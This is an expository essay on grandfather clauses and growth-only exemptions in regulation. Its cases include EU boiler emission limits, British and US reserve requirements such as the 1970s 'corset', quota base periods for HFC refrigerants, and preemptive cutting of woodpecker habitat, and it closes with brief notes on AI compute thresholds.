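# Grandfather clauses and existing-stock exemptions in regulating new technologies

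## What a grandfather clause is and the forms it takes

A grandfather clause exempts, wholly or for a time, what already existed when a rule took effect. For example, the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2015/2193 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2015) limits the sulphur dioxide, nitrogen oxides and dust that medium-sized combustion plants may emit, and it sets 20 December 2018 as the dividing date between new and existing plants. A 10-megawatt gas boiler started on 21 December 2018 had to meet the limits immediately, while an identical boiler started two days earlier did not have to meet them until 1 January 2025. A 5-megawatt boiler started on that earlier date would have until 1 January 2030.

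The two boilers are the same machine and differ only in their dates. The *cut-off date* separates what is exempt from what the rule covers. The *existing stock* is everything of the regulated kind already built, sold, issued or released on that date. Some rules exempt an amount instead of particular objects. This amount, called the *base*, is how much a firm may keep free of the rule, usually its own past level, and the rule applies only to the excess.

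The economist Stavins (2005), in *The Effects of Vintage-Differentiated Environmental Regulation*, treats grandfathering as the most common case of a broader practice, in which units that enter service later face stricter standards. Under his definition, older units may be exempt from the new rule or face a weaker version of it. He finds the practice throughout US regulation, in rules on air and water pollution, drinking water, hazardous waste, vehicles, workplace safety, consumer products and buildings.

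The name comes from voting law. According to the Constitution Annotated's *Fifteenth Amendment* (2017), several Southern states, starting in 1895, let people who had been voters on 1 January 1867, and their descendants, register without passing a literacy test. Almost no Black citizens could qualify, because the date fell before the Fifteenth Amendment barred racial discrimination in voting in 1870. Oklahoma put a permanent version into its constitution, with a cut-off date of 1 January 1866. *American Constitutionalism*, by Gillman, Graber and Whittington, reports that 57 of the 55,684 African-Americans in the state as of 1900 could meet that requirement. The U.S. Supreme Court struck down Oklahoma's clause in *Guinn v. United States* (1915).

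### Four forms

**Exemption by date.** US design specifications for overhead cranes apply only to those "constructed and installed on or after August 31, 1971", according to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, OSHA (1997). OSHA (1992) said it had no specific standard requiring older cranes to conform. This exemption has no end date. Under many other laws, an old item loses its exemption once the owner has changed it enough. The test for when a changed item counts as new is called a *modification test*.

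The choice of date can matter a great deal in this form. The federal government told the U.S. Supreme Court that Oklahoma's clause would not have discriminated by race if the state had used 1871 instead of 1866, because by 1871 the Fifteenth Amendment had already removed racial restrictions from the older voting laws to which the clause referred. The dates regulators choose seldom have such serious consequences, but they still affect who benefits.

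**Exemption of a quantity.** A *growth-only rule* applies only to increases above a base amount. Under some reserve requirements, for example, a bank that held $100 million in deposits on the cut-off date and holds $130 million today would have to set aside reserves against only $30 million. The exemption belongs to the firm and not to any particular deposit, so the bank keeps its $100 million base even if all the original customers have since withdrawn their money.

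Some rules extend an existing product's advantage to new products that resemble it. In the United States, the maker of a medical device can often get clearance by showing that it is substantially equivalent to a device already legally on sale, which takes less evidence than an entirely new device would need.

**Some exemptions delay compliance until a fixed date**, as with the boilers at the start of this section. The date or event that ends an exemption is its *sunset*. For existing boilers above 5 megawatts, the main sunset was 1 January 2025. The European Union said the delay was needed to give owners time to adapt existing plants technically.

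Actual laws mix these forms, sometimes within one article. Alongside the delay for boilers, the European Union allows national governments to exempt plants that run for no more than 500 hours a year, averaged over several years. Exempted plants that burn solid fuel must still keep their dust emissions below a limit, which is 200 milligrams per cubic metre for existing plants and 100 for new ones. The law sets no date for the two limits to converge. It therefore combines a postponement with a small exemption by date, which lasts as long as the old plant does.

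### Three meanings of "unchecked"

A grandfather clause can leave the existing stock unchecked in three separate ways: nothing limits its size, no one reviews its quality or safety, or its share of the total does not shrink. A rule can handle one of these well and another badly.

A cut-off date limits the size of the exempt group, because no new crane can qualify. The number of exempt cranes can only fall, though nothing in the design rule makes it fall. A base similarly keeps the bank's exempt amount at $100 million, however large the bank becomes. Easier approval by resemblance sets no such limit, because each newly cleared device joins the favoured group and can serve as the comparison for the next one. The group may therefore keep growing for decades.

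Exempt equipment can still be subject to varying degrees of review. The old crane's exemption from newer design specifications does not necessarily free its owner from other safety duties. For the boilers, the European Union required existing plants above 5 megawatts to have a permit or be on a public register by 1 January 2024, a year before the emission limits applied to them. For smaller plants, the corresponding dates are 1 January 2029 and 1 January 2030. During that year, a regulator has a list of plants that it cannot yet hold to the limits. This is a weak check, but without a list the regulator cannot tell how much the exemption covers.

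The most common defence of exempting old units is that new ones will soon outnumber them, so the exempt share of the total can shrink even if the old units are left alone. Whether this works depends mostly on how large the old stock is and how quickly new units are added.

### How fast the exempt share falls

Suppose that everything in use on the cut-off date is exempt and that nothing can join the exempt group afterwards. Call the number of items on that date $N$. If owners retire a fraction $d$ of the exempt items each year, then $N(1-d)^t$ of them are left after $t$ years. Meanwhile the total, old and new together, grows at a yearly rate $g$ and reaches $N(1+g)^t$. Dividing one by the other removes $N$:

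$$\text{exempt share after } t \text{ years} = \left(\frac{1-d}{1+g}\right)^t$$

In a slow-growing industry, with $g$ = 2% and $d$ = 1%, the share after ten years is $(0.99/1.02)^{10}$, or about 74%, and it takes roughly 23 years to fall to half. If the total instead triples every year ($g$ = 200%) and nothing is retired, the share after two years is $(1/3)^2$, or about 11%.

In the slow industry, owners have scrapped nearly a tenth of the exempt items, but the exempt share is still about three-quarters. In the fast industry, the exempt share has fallen to 11% only because new items have been added. Every exempt item there is still running, so there are as many of them to worry about as before.

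Tripling every year would be unrealistic for boilers, but some quantities in AI do grow at about that pace. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that the computation used to train the leading systems has doubled about every six months, or quadrupled each year. This measures the size of training runs rather than the number of AI systems in use, so it cannot simply be used as $g$ in the formula.

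The formula needs adjusting for some of the four forms. Under a growth-only rule, the exempt base does not wear out, so $d$ is zero and the exempt share falls only through growth. The bank above, with $100 million exempt out of $130 million, has an exempt share of 77%. A sunset reduces the share to zero on its date, whatever the growth rate. The formula fails for easier approval by resemblance, because new products keep entering the favoured group.

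The exemption can also change $g$ and $d$, which is a reason to distrust any forecast that takes them as given. Stavins argues from standard investment theory that when new equipment has to meet a costly standard and old equipment does not, owners keep the old for longer and buy less of the new. If owners in the slow example respond by retiring nothing, the exempt share after ten years is 82% instead of 74%. If the higher cost of new equipment also cuts growth from 2% to 1%, the share is about 91%. These figures are illustrations, not estimates, but both effects raise the exempt share, so a lawmaker who takes $g$ and $d$ from the years before the rule will expect that share to fall faster than it does.

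Even a correct share of the total is not a share of the harm. Old plants typically emit the vast majority of a sector's pollution, according to Stavins, which a simple count of plants could easily hide. If $s$ is the exempt share and an exempt item does $k$ times as much harm as a new one, then

$$\text{exempt share of harm} = \frac{ks}{ks + (1-s)}$$

If 11% of items are exempt and each does ten times as much harm as a new one, the exempt items cause about 56% of the harm. If each does a tenth as much harm as a new one, they cause about 1%. The harm also depends on how much each item is used. A boiler that runs for 500 hours a year is on for less than 6% of the time, so a count of such boilers overstates their emissions.

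Older factories tend to be dirtier than new ones, so for them $k$ is usually above one. For AI, $k$ could be above or below one. Newer models are generally more capable, so for dangers that rise with capability, an old model probably does less harm than a new one. But an old model could do more harm if it has poor safeguards and many people still use it.

### Terms for AI

*Training compute* is the number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model, counted in *FLOP* (floating-point operations, such as additions or multiplications). A *compute threshold* is an amount of training compute above which legal duties apply to a model or its developer; the EU AI Act has one at $10^{25}$ FLOP. *Beyond Training* (2026) compared the existing regimes and found none that attaches a duty to the computation used to run a model after training. A *capability threshold* is based instead on a level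 of measured ability, such as how much a model can help with a cyberattack. An *open-weight model* is one whose developer has published its trained parameters, or weights, so that anyone can copy, run and alter it.

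## Reserve requirements that applied only to growth

A reserve requirement makes a bank hold part of its deposits as cash or in an account at the central bank. If the ratio is 10%, a bank that takes in £100 must hold £10 and can lend the other £90. The £10 often earns nothing, while the bank still pays the depositor interest on it, so the requirement works much like a tax. Santoni (1985), in *The Monetary Control Act, Reserve Taxes and the Stock Prices*, calculated the tax for a US bank with $100 million in demand deposits under the rules that applied before 1980. The bank had to hold $11.48 million in reserves, and at an interest rate of 8% it gave up about $918,000 a year. This is an upper limit, because the bank would have kept some reserves anyway.

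Most reserve requirements apply to all of a bank's deposits, old and new. Britain and the United States have also tried requirements that applied only to amounts above a base. These cases are useful for studying growth-only rules because the authorities regularly counted the amounts above and below the base.

### Average and marginal ratios

Call the base $B$ and the bank's actual liabilities $L$, meaning the deposits and other borrowings that the rule covers. If the bank has to hold a fraction $m$ of everything above the base, its reserves are $m(L-B)$. Dividing by $L$ gives the average ratio:

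$$\text{average ratio} = m\left(1-\frac{B}{L}\right)$$

For $B$ = 100, $L$ = 120 and $m$ = 50%, the bank holds reserves of 10, or 8.3% of its liabilities. But it has to set aside half of any additional unit it takes in, so the rule weighs much more heavily on a decision to grow than on the bank's business as a whole.

Suppose depositors receive interest at a rate $i$ and reserves earn nothing. To have £1 to lend, the bank must raise $1/(1-m)$ pounds and pay interest on all of it, so the cost of usable funds from a new deposit is

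$$\text{cost} = \frac{i}{1-m}$$

With $i$ = 12% and $m$ = 50%, the bank has to earn 24% on a new loan to cover the interest. An ordinary requirement of 8.3% on all 120 would require the same 10 in reserves but raise the cost of new funds only to 13.1%.

This difference was the main argument for the British scheme of the 1970s, which was designed by Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England. In memos from November 1973, reprinted in *Competition and Credit Control* (Goodhart, 2014), he told the Bank's governors that a ratio on the total would either damage bank profits too much or be too low to affect the rates that banks offered on additional deposits. In the example above, an ordinary ratio would have to be 50% to make new funds cost 24%, and the bank would have to lock up 60 instead of 10.

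The fraction $B/L$ is the exempt share from the previous section. It shrinks as a bank outgrows a fixed base, so the average ratio rises. The average ratio is 25% at $L$ = 200 and 45% at $L$ = 1,000. After enough years of growth, the rule is nearly the same as a 50% requirement on all of $L$.

Goodhart saw a fixed base as a problem, because the ordinary growth of banking would push more and more business into the penalised range. He estimated that if banks had to hand over 30% of growth above a starting point, and their interest-bearing deposits grew by 15%, they would have handed over about £1,000 million within a year. He proposed a base that rose by 1% a month instead. A rising base is easier for banks to accept, but it removes the gradual tightening, because a bank that grows as fast as its base never has to hold reserves under the rule, however large it becomes.

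### Banknotes, 1844–45

In the early nineteenth century, many British banks issued their own notes. The Bank Charter Act 1844 barred bankers anywhere in the United Kingdom from issuing notes unless they were lawfully doing so on 6 May 1844. It also capped private issuers in England at their past circulation, so they could continue issuing notes but could not expand.

A year later, the UK Parliament's *Bank Notes (Scotland) Act 1845* required Scottish banks to hold coin only against growth in their note circulation. Tax commissioners worked out each bank's average circulation over the year before 1 May 1845 and certified that amount as its base. From 6 December 1845, a bank could exceed its base only by the amount of gold and silver coin at its head office. For example, a bank with a base of £100,000 and £30,000 in coin there could have £130,000 of notes in circulation. Coin at its branches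 did not count, and silver counted only up to a quarter of the value of the gold. If a bank's four-week average went over the limit, it forfeited a sum equal to the excess. Another 1845 Act set the same type of rule for Ireland.

In the notation above, $m$ is 100%. Each additional £1 note required another £1 of coin, so issuing it gave the bank nothing extra to lend. However, the base was the bank's whole past circulation, with nothing deducted for the coin it already had, so a bank with £30,000 of coin at its head office in December 1845 could issue another £30,000 of notes without acquiring any more coin.

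The certified exempt amounts for all the Scottish banks totalled £3,087,209 in 1845. This total could not rise under the Act, since no new bank could obtain a certificate, and when two issuing banks merged, the commissioners added their exempt amounts together. If circulation reached twice the exempt total, about £6.2 million, the banks would need to hold coin against half of it. At five times the total, about £15.4 million, they would need coin against four-fifths.

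The Act limited the size of the exempt stock, whose share of the total could shrink as the total grew. It also required banks to send in weekly accounts of their notes and coin, allowed officials to examine the books and count the coin, and had each bank's figures published in the *London Gazette* every four weeks. But it did not require banks to hold coin against the exempt notes, so a bank that stayed at or below its base could lawfully hold none.

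The rule also left out bank deposits. Under the 1844 Act, a note was in circulation from the day a bank issued it until the day it came back. A customer who deposited £100 in notes at the issuing bank therefore reduced the bank's circulation by £100, even though the bank still owed him the money. Deposits were left out because the Act's supporters, known as the Currency School, regarded coin and notes as money, but not deposits, and so believed that limiting notes limited money. A bank could still expand through deposits, whatever happened to its notes.

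### Britain's corset, 1973–80

By the 1970s deposits were the main concern. The Bank of England gave up its ceilings on bank lending in 1971, and lending to the private sector grew by 33% during 1973, according to the Bank's March 1982 review, *The supplementary special deposits scheme*. Banks raised the money by bidding for *wholesale deposits*, large deposits that pay market interest rates. They sometimes bid so high that a company could borrow on its overdraft and redeposit the money at a profit. This "round tripping" inflated the statistics for both loans and deposits.

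The government did not want to raise interest rates, which was the obvious remedy. Goodhart recalls that on 15 November 1973 the Chancellor passed on the Prime Minister's demand for another method. Goodhart's memo proposing one is dated four days later. The resulting scheme required a bank to place part of its excess growth in a non-interest-bearing account at the Bank of England. Gilbert Wood nicknamed it the "corset" because it was an external constraint to conceal internal flab.

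The Bank of England switched the corset on three times. It measured each bank's interest-bearing sterling deposits, averaged over three months, against a base.

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced | 17 December 1973 | 18 November 1976 | 8 June 1978 |
| Base: average over | October–December 1973 | August–October 1976 | November 1977–April 1978 |
| Free growth | 8% over six months, then 1.5% a month | 3% over six months, then 0.5% a month | 4% up to August–October 1978, then 1% a month |
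| Excess that required a 5% deposit | First 1%; from November 1974, first 3% | First 3% | First 3% |
| Excess that required a 25% deposit | From 1% to 3%; from November 1974, 3% to 5% | From 3% to 5% | From 3% to 5% |
| Excess that required a 50% deposit | Over 3%; from November 1974, over 5% | Over 5% | Over 5% |
| Exempt banks | Under £3 million, later £5 million | Under £5 million | Under £10 million |
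| Ended | 28 February 1975 | 11 August 1977 | 18 June 1980 |

Banks also had time to adjust. The Bank of England's *Credit control* (1974) records that when the Bank announced the first activation, it said no deposit would be due until the scheme had run for six months.

#### One penalty worked through

The penalty depends on what the excess is a percentage of. The Bank of England's *Credit control notices* (1978) set the free level for September to November 1978 at 105% of the base average and tie the deposit rates to the "excess rate of growth". Since growth is measured from the base, the excess is most naturally read as percentage points of the base, although the notices do not state this explicitly.

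Take a bank with a base of £100 million whose average for those three months was £112 million. Its free level was £105 million, so it was £7 million over. It owed 5% of the first £3 million, 25% of the next £2 million and 50% of the last £2 million:

$$0.15 + 0.50 + 1.00 = £1.65\text{ million}$$

If the percentages instead referred to the free level of £105 million, the answer would be £1.56 million, so the choice of reading makes little difference.

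A deposit of £1.65 million is only 1.5% of the bank's £112 million. With interest at 12%, it would cost the bank about £198,000 a year. At the same interest rate, additional usable funds cost 12.6% in the lowest band, 16% in the middle one and 24% in the top one. A bank could therefore go slightly over its limit at little cost, but it had a strong reason not to go far over.

#### What the banks paid

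Banks deposited almost nothing for most of the time the scheme was in force. Deposits did not exceed £6 million in any month of the first activation, and they were about £1 million in the second. In the third, they stayed at £10 million or less until the end of November 1979, then reached £104 million in February 1980 and £456 million in July.

According to the Bank of England's breakdown by band, £27 million of the £456 million came from the 5% band, £63 million from the 25% band and £366 million from the 50% band. Dividing each amount by its rate gives £540 million, £252 million and £732 million, or a total of about £1.5 billion of deposits above the free levels. The same calculation for February gives a total of about £540 million, so the excess almost tripled in five months.

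The scheme's end date was probably part of the reason. The government announced in its March 1980 Budget that the scheme would lapse in June. The Bank of England thought some banks may have chosen to pay the higher penalties for a few months to keep or increase their market share. A 50% deposit is a much weaker deterrent when a bank expects the money back by August than when it expects to leave it in place for years.

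The small payments before 1980 could mean that the corset held banks back or that banks found it easy to avoid, and there is evidence for both. In all three activations, interest rates on wholesale deposits tended to fall relative to the banks' base lending rates, which suggests that banks were bidding less aggressively for them. But banks could also lower their measured deposits through the *discount houses*, firms that dealt in short-term debt and were not subject to the corset.

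Under the corset, banks could subtract money lent to a discount house from their deposits, unless they were also counting that loan towards the reserve asset ratio. This separate requirement obliged them to hold liquid assets equal to at least 12.5% of their eligible liabilities. A bank with more liquid assets than it needed could stop counting some of its discount house loans towards the ratio and subtract them from its deposits instead. Its measured deposits then fell even though no customer had withdrawn money. The discount house could also use money from the banks to buy commercial debts from them, which moved some lending to a firm outside the corset. This could continue until the banks had no spare liquid assets or the discount houses reached their own limit, which was twenty times their capital for most private debts. Banks paid large penalties only when both limits were close.

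#### Lending that moved off the books

The most visible way around the corset was the *bank bill*. A company that needed £1 million for three months would normally borrow it from a bank, which would fund the loan with a deposit. Instead, the company could write a bill promising to pay £1 million in three months, and the bank could guarantee it. The company would get its money from an investor who bought the bill and might otherwise have made a deposit. For the investor, the bill was about as safe and easy to sell as a certificate of deposit. The bank would still bear the loss if the company failed to pay, but no deposit would appear on its books, so the financing would not count under the corset.

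Bills held outside the banking system rose from about £350 million to £500 million during the first activation, and from £320 million to a peak of £430 million during the second. They had fallen to £150 million by early 1978. In the third activation they rose to a peak of nearly £2,700 million in the second quarter of 1980, considerably more than the £1,500 million excess on which banks were paying penalties at about the same time. They fell below £500 million after the corset was abolished. Some of these bills would have existed without the corset, but their rise and fall match its dates closely.

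The Bank of England could have brought the bills under the corset, but it argued that borrowers and lenders would then have found channels that were harder to measure. Large companies might have lent to each other directly or issued bills without a bank's guarantee. With bank bills, observers could at least estimate how much lending had escaped the corset and add it back to the money figures, as many did. This is a reasonable defence of the statistics, but in making it the Bank in effect conceded that the corset could not control the total amount of credit.

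After the UK abolished exchange controls in October 1979, residents could also get around the corset by depositing money with banks abroad and borrowing from them. The Governor of the Bank of England asked UK banks not to book business offshore to avoid the corset, but he had no such influence over foreign banks.

#### Growth before the base dates

A bank that expects a growth-only rule has a reason to grow first, because whatever it adds during the base period is exempt. Between July 1977 and June 1978, when the corset was not in force, interest-bearing deposits under the scheme grew by 21%, while the broad money supply grew by 14%. Many people expected the corset to return, and banks appear to have issued more certificates of deposit and used part of the money to buy bills from the discount houses.

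The 21% increase probably overstates how much banks were preparing. While the corset was off, banks had no reason to use the discount houses to keep their measured deposits down, so some of the increase was old business returning to their balance sheets. The Bank of England said only that the corset may have tended to move growth from one period to another.

It responded by backdating the base. The scheme announced in June 1978 used the average from November 1977 to April 1978. A bank that had grown steadily by 21% over the year to June would have been about 7% above its base when the scheme was announced. The free growth allowed up to August–October was only 4%, so the bank would have had to shrink to stay within that allowance. Backdating worked against last-minute growth, but it could not undo whatever growth a bank had added before or during the base period in expectation of the rule.

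#### Small banks and fast-growing banks

The corset gave every covered bank the same free growth rate, which was hard on banks that had been growing quickly from a low base. Smaller and more specialised banks complained that they had no sister banks to move business to, and the Bank of England exempted the smallest partly for this reason. In the third activation the exempt banks grew disproportionately fast, and banking groups seem to have had some scope to move business from covered banks to exempt ones.

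The rules for a bank that outgrew the exemption were generous too. Its base was the higher of its actual deposits in the base period and a notional figure. In the Bank of England's example, a bank first reached an average of £10 million in August–October 1978, when the free level was 104% of the base, so its notional base was £10 million divided by 1.04, or £9,615,385. If the bank had held only £1 million in the base period, nearly all of its tenfold growth would have become part of its exempt amount.

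Covered banks could also take advantage of the monthly counting day. Some appear to have persuaded customers to borrow from one of the big high-street banks over that day and to come back afterwards. The loans were then on the big bank's balance sheet when the Bank of England counted.

Competitors outside the scheme also grew faster than the banks, although the cause is less clear. Building societies, which took savings and made home loans, held about £17 billion of personal savings in 1973, about the same as the banks. By 1980 the building societies held £42 billion and the banks £30 billion. The Bank of England pointed to other possible reasons, including the societies' tax treatment and their appeal to small savers.

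#### Abolition and the Bank's verdict

In the month to mid-July 1980, just after the scheme was abolished, the interest-bearing deposits it had covered rose by about 14%, equal to fourteen months of growth at the 1% monthly rate it had exempted. In the same month, bills held outside the banking system fell by £1,000 million and private deposits rose by £3,000 million, so much of the apparent growth was existing business returning to the banks' books. The authorities could not tell how much, which made the money figures difficult to use for months afterwards.

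The Bank of England nevertheless defended the scheme in 1982. It concluded that the corset had largely achieved its original purposes of containing wholesale deposits and discouraging round tripping. It also thought that announcing the scheme may have helped the government sell its debt by persuading investors that interest rates had peaked. It argued that a temporary control can have real effects because building markets that bypass it takes time and money.

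It argued that both long and short use cause trouble. If a control stays on, markets outside it develop, and if it goes on and off, banks grow before it starts and rebound after it ends. It saw the worst danger in keeping a supposedly temporary scheme too long for fear of what would happen on removal. The record fits this criticism fairly well. The first two activations lasted about 14 and 9 months and had modest leaks. The third lasted two years and had by far the largest leak, although credit demand was also strong and exchange controls ended partway through.

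How much the corset slowed credit remains unknown. Each activation was part of a package that usually included higher interest rates, and the Bank of England said it was impossible to know what would have happened without the corset. Goodhart had told the governors in 1973 that most of the business banks turned away would flow through other channels, as some later did in the bill leak, and that the effect would be mainly cosmetic.

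The exempt amount under the corset could grow beyond the original stock of deposits, because the free level rose every month. A bank that stayed within its free growth was fully exempt, and the bank in the worked example was still exempt on £105 million of its £112 million, or 94%. The exempt share therefore had little tendency to fall. The old deposits remained subject to the 12.5% reserve asset ratio, but the corset was based only on how much a bank had borrowed and involved no review of whether the loans those deposits funded were sound.

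### The US marginal reserve requirement, 1979–80

On 6 October 1979 the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, introduced an 8% reserve requirement on growth in banks' *managed liabilities*, the funds a bank seeks out when it wants to lend more. The Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas' *Circular No. 80-49* (1980) lists them as deposits of $100,000 or more that mature in under a year, dollars borrowed through the Eurodollar market outside the United States, short-term borrowing against US government securities, and certain loans from institutions outside the Federal Reserve System.

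A bank's base was its average managed liabilities from 13 to 26 September 1979 or $100 million, whichever was larger. The base period had ended ten days before the announcement, so banks could not raise their bases in response. A bank with $20 million of managed liabilities could increase them to $100 million before the reserve requirement applied. The requirement covered all growth above the base.

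The rate was much lower than in the upper bands of the corset. If a bank paid 12% for its funds, an 8% requirement raised the cost of usable new money to 13.0%. The 10% requirement that applied from April 1980 raised it to 13.3%. A bank with a good lending opportunity might well pay that, but few loans would justify the 24% cost under the corset.

#### Cutting the base

In March 1980, as part of President Carter's programme against inflation, the Federal Reserve raised the ratio to 10% and cut the base by 7% or by the fall in the bank's foreign lending since September, whichever was greater. The $100 million floor stayed. According to the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas' *Circular No. 80-56* (1980), the base could fall further after 12 March. The main circular ties these later cuts to continued declines in foreign loans. Without such an adjustment, a bank could have called in foreign loans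 and lent the money at home while staying within its original base.

The general cut in the base made some previously exempt liabilities subject to the reserve requirement. Until March, a bank with a base of $1,000 million had to hold no reserves under the rule if its managed liabilities had stayed at that level and its foreign lending had not changed. Then its base fell to $930 million, and it had to hold 10% of the $70 million difference, or $7 million. For a bank with the same original base whose managed liabilities had grown to $1,100 million, the required reserves rose from $8 million to $17 million.

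Santoni records that the Federal Reserve raised the base by 7.5% from 29 May, lowered the ratio to 5% from 12 June and set it to zero in July. The increase almost exactly undid the earlier cut, raising a $930 million base to $999.75 million. The bank that had never grown therefore had to hold reserves against its old borrowing for only about two months.

The March 1980 rules also covered lenders that the 1979 rule had missed. Banks outside the Federal Reserve System had to deposit 10% of any growth in their managed liabilities above a base. The base was the larger of $100 million and their level in the two weeks to 12 March 1980, so anything they had added since September was exempt. Money market funds, which pool savers' money and invest it in short-term debt, had to deposit 15% of any growth in their assets after 14 March. Established funds therefore made no deposit on the assets they already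 held, but a fund founded in April had no earlier assets to exempt.

#### What it did to credit

Credit and interest rates fell sharply in the spring of 1980, but the marginal requirement was only one of several possible causes. The economy was in a recession, with output falling at an annual rate of 10% in the second quarter. The government had also introduced restraints on consumer credit and asked banks to keep loan growth within 6–9%. The Federal Reserve Board's *Sixty-Seventh Annual Report* (1981) attributes the fall in demand for money and credit to both the steep decline in economic activity and the credit restraint programme. That explanation does not isolate the effect of the marginal requirement, whose rate never exceeded 10%, and the size of that effect remains uncertain.

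The rule capped the exempt stock more firmly than the corset did because the base did not rise each month, and it briefly reduced the stock. Banks with a base above the floor had to report their foreign loans so that the Federal Reserve could recalculate the base, and older reserve requirements still applied to ordinary deposits. But the marginal requirement itself involved no judgment about whether existing borrowing was risky. It also did not last long enough for growth to dilute the exempt share much. At its original base, a bank whose managed liabilities grew by 10% over the nine months would still have been exempt on 91% of them.

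## How the base is set, and growth before it is fixed

The Federal Reserve prevented last-minute growth in 1979 by using a base period that had already ended. Besides choosing the date, a regulator has to decide how long a period to average over, whether to use each firm's own past or a benchmark common to all firms, and whether to fix the base or keep updating it. These choices all affect how much a firm gains by expanding early.

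### What early growth is worth

Suppose a firm's base is its average output over $n$ years. Each unit of base is worth $p$ a year to the firm, because it avoids a charge or allows a sale that the rule would otherwise forbid. A firm that produces an extra $x$ units in one of the base years raises its base by $x/n$ for as long as the rule lasts. If that is $T$ years, the gain, ignoring interest, is

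$$\text{gain} = \frac{pxT}{n}$$

If the firm loses $c$ on each extra unit, expanding early is profitable if $c < pT/n$. With a three-year average ($n = 3$), a rule that lasts 15 years ($T = 15$) and $p$ = €10, the firm would accept a loss of up to €50 on each extra unit.

Averaging over ten years lowers that limit to €15. The firm could still raise its base by one full unit, but it would have to produce the extra unit in all ten years. However, a long window disadvantages growing firms. If a firm's output went from 100 to 200 to 400 over three years, its base is the average, 233, or 58% of its current output, while a firm that produced 400 in each of those years gets a base of 400.

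If the window closed before anyone expected the rule, firms gain nothing from early growth, because they cannot change their past output. If the regulator announces the window before it opens, firms can earn the full gain. Often firms have to guess which years will count. In the example above, a firm that sees a 20% chance that this year will count towards a three-year average would still accept a loss of up to €10 a unit. A base backdated to just before the announcement, like the corset's in 1978, therefore only partly deters early growth when firms expect the rule.

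### Refrigerants: one treaty, two base periods

Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) are powerful greenhouse gases used as refrigerants in air conditioners. In October 2016, governments agreed to cut them under the Kigali Amendment to the treaty that protects the ozone layer. The amendment based developed countries' limits on their HFC use in 2011–2013, which had already passed. It based the limits for China and most other developing countries on their use in 2020–2022, so producers there had more than three years' notice.

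In 2019 Chinese producers added capacity for 80,000 tonnes a year of R32, the main refrigerant for home air conditioners, and 90,000 tonnes a year of two other HFCs. CCR's *A transformation from the second generation to the third generation* (2020), a trade-press article, reported that some had sped up construction to be ready before the base years and compete for larger quotas.

They then sold at a loss for much of the base period. According to the Chinese newspaper Securities Times, R32 sold for 12,000–14,000 yuan a tonne and cost about 18,000 to make. Juhua, the largest R32 producer, sold 46% more HFCs in 2020 than in 2019 at prices 32% lower, and its net profit fell from 899 million yuan to 95 million. Weak demand during the pandemic also pushed prices down, but the companies were open about competing for quotas. One told the newspaper that it had stopped making R32 near the end of the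 base period because its past output would already earn it about enough quota. Another asked why anyone would sell at a loss in 2023, when sales no longer affected the quota.

In a note explaining its draft plan for 2024 hydrofluorocarbon quotas (*《2024年度氢氟碳化物配额总量设定与分配实施方案（征求意见稿）》编制说明*), China's Ministry of Ecology and Environment wrote that producers had kept supply ample during the base years to raise their quotas.

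The draft plan from China's Ministry of Ecology and Environment, *2024年度氢氟碳化物配额总量设定与分配实施方案（征求意见稿）*, sets each producer's yearly quota for each HFC at its average annual output over the three base years. Each extra tonne of yearly quota therefore required three extra tonnes of production. At a loss of 4,000–6,000 yuan per tonne produced, it cost 12,000–18,000 yuan.

By February 2024, under the new quotas, the R32 price had recovered to 21,000–25,000 yuan a tonne, according to the brokerage note *含氟制冷剂行业点评* (Yang and Zhang, 2024). If production still cost 18,000 yuan, a tonne of quota was worth 3,000–7,000 yuan a year. At the midpoints, a producer would recover its losses in three years, before China has to make its first cut, of 10%, in 2029. Prices kept rising through 2024 and 2025, according to the appliance industry site CHEAA, so producers probably recovered their losses sooner. This rough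 calculation suggests that selling at a loss for three years was a sensible investment for an individual firm.

Early growth raised China's national limit as well as individual companies' quotas, because both depend on the same three years of output. Under a fixed limit, it would only have shifted quota from one company to another. The campaign group EIA UK calculated in *China's emissions of climate-harming refrigerants now more than a fifth* that China's HFC use in 2023 was only 85% of the limit that took effect the next year. The race for quotas cannot explain all of that gap, because the treaty also added to China's limit 65% of the baseline for an older family of refrigerants, and some producers cut back after the base years.

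China banned new or larger plants for five HFCs from 1 January 2022, according to IGSD's *China Issues Policy to Control New Production Capacity for Selected HFCs*. But it exempted projects that already had their environmental impact assessment reports, and by then two of the three base years were over.

Under a law enacted on 27 December 2020, the US Environmental Protection Agency based each company's allowances on its three highest years between 2011 and 2019 (EPA, 2021). Those years had all ended before the law passed, but a company that expected such a law after the 2016 agreement could still have built up its record from 2017 to 2019, although it could not have known which years would count.

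Because the base is the average of a company's highest three years, a bad year also does not lower it. Suppose one importer brought in 130 tonnes a year until 2013 and 60 tonnes a year afterwards, while another brought in a steady 100. The first gets a base of 130 and the second 100, although the first now imports much less. EPA limited this effect somewhat by giving these allowances only to companies that were still producing or importing in 2020.

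### Cutting trees before the woodpeckers arrive

Firms can also act early to keep something out of a rule. Under the US Endangered Species Act, a landowner may not damage the habitat of an endangered species on their land, but the owner of identical land next door may cut down the trees if the species has not settled there. The red-cockaded woodpecker usually nests in pines more than 70 years old, so an owner who cuts pines before they reach that age can prevent the restriction from ever applying. Estimates of the timber income lost by protecting one colony ranged from $30,000 to $200,000.

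In *Preemptive Habitat Destruction under the Endangered Species Act*, Lueck and Michael (2003) tested whether owners in North Carolina did this. They used 1,199 forest plots surveyed in 1984 and 1990, and counted the woodpecker colonies within 5, 10 and 15 miles of each plot as a measure of how likely its owner was to face restrictions. They compared harvests on plots with many or few colonies nearby, adjusting for the age and value of the timber, the type of pine, the quality of the site and the type of owner.

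The predicted chance that a 50-year-old stand would be harvested over the period was 44.1% with no colonies within 15 miles and 50.9% with 171, the average in the area where the birds were most common. Owners in that area also cut their trees about 3.3 years younger than owners with only seven colonies nearby. Lueck and Michael thought it more likely that a few owners had made large changes than that everyone had made a small one. If a tenth of owners had cut at 40 years instead of 70, the average harvest age would have fallen by about three years.

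The effect was not statistically significant for colonies within five miles. This could be because some of those plots were already under restrictions, so their owners could not cut. The estimated habitat loss also varied with the distance used, from enough for 25 colonies to enough for 76. Zhang's *Endangered Species and Timber Harvesting* also found that owners near known or suspected woodpecker habitat were more likely to cut.

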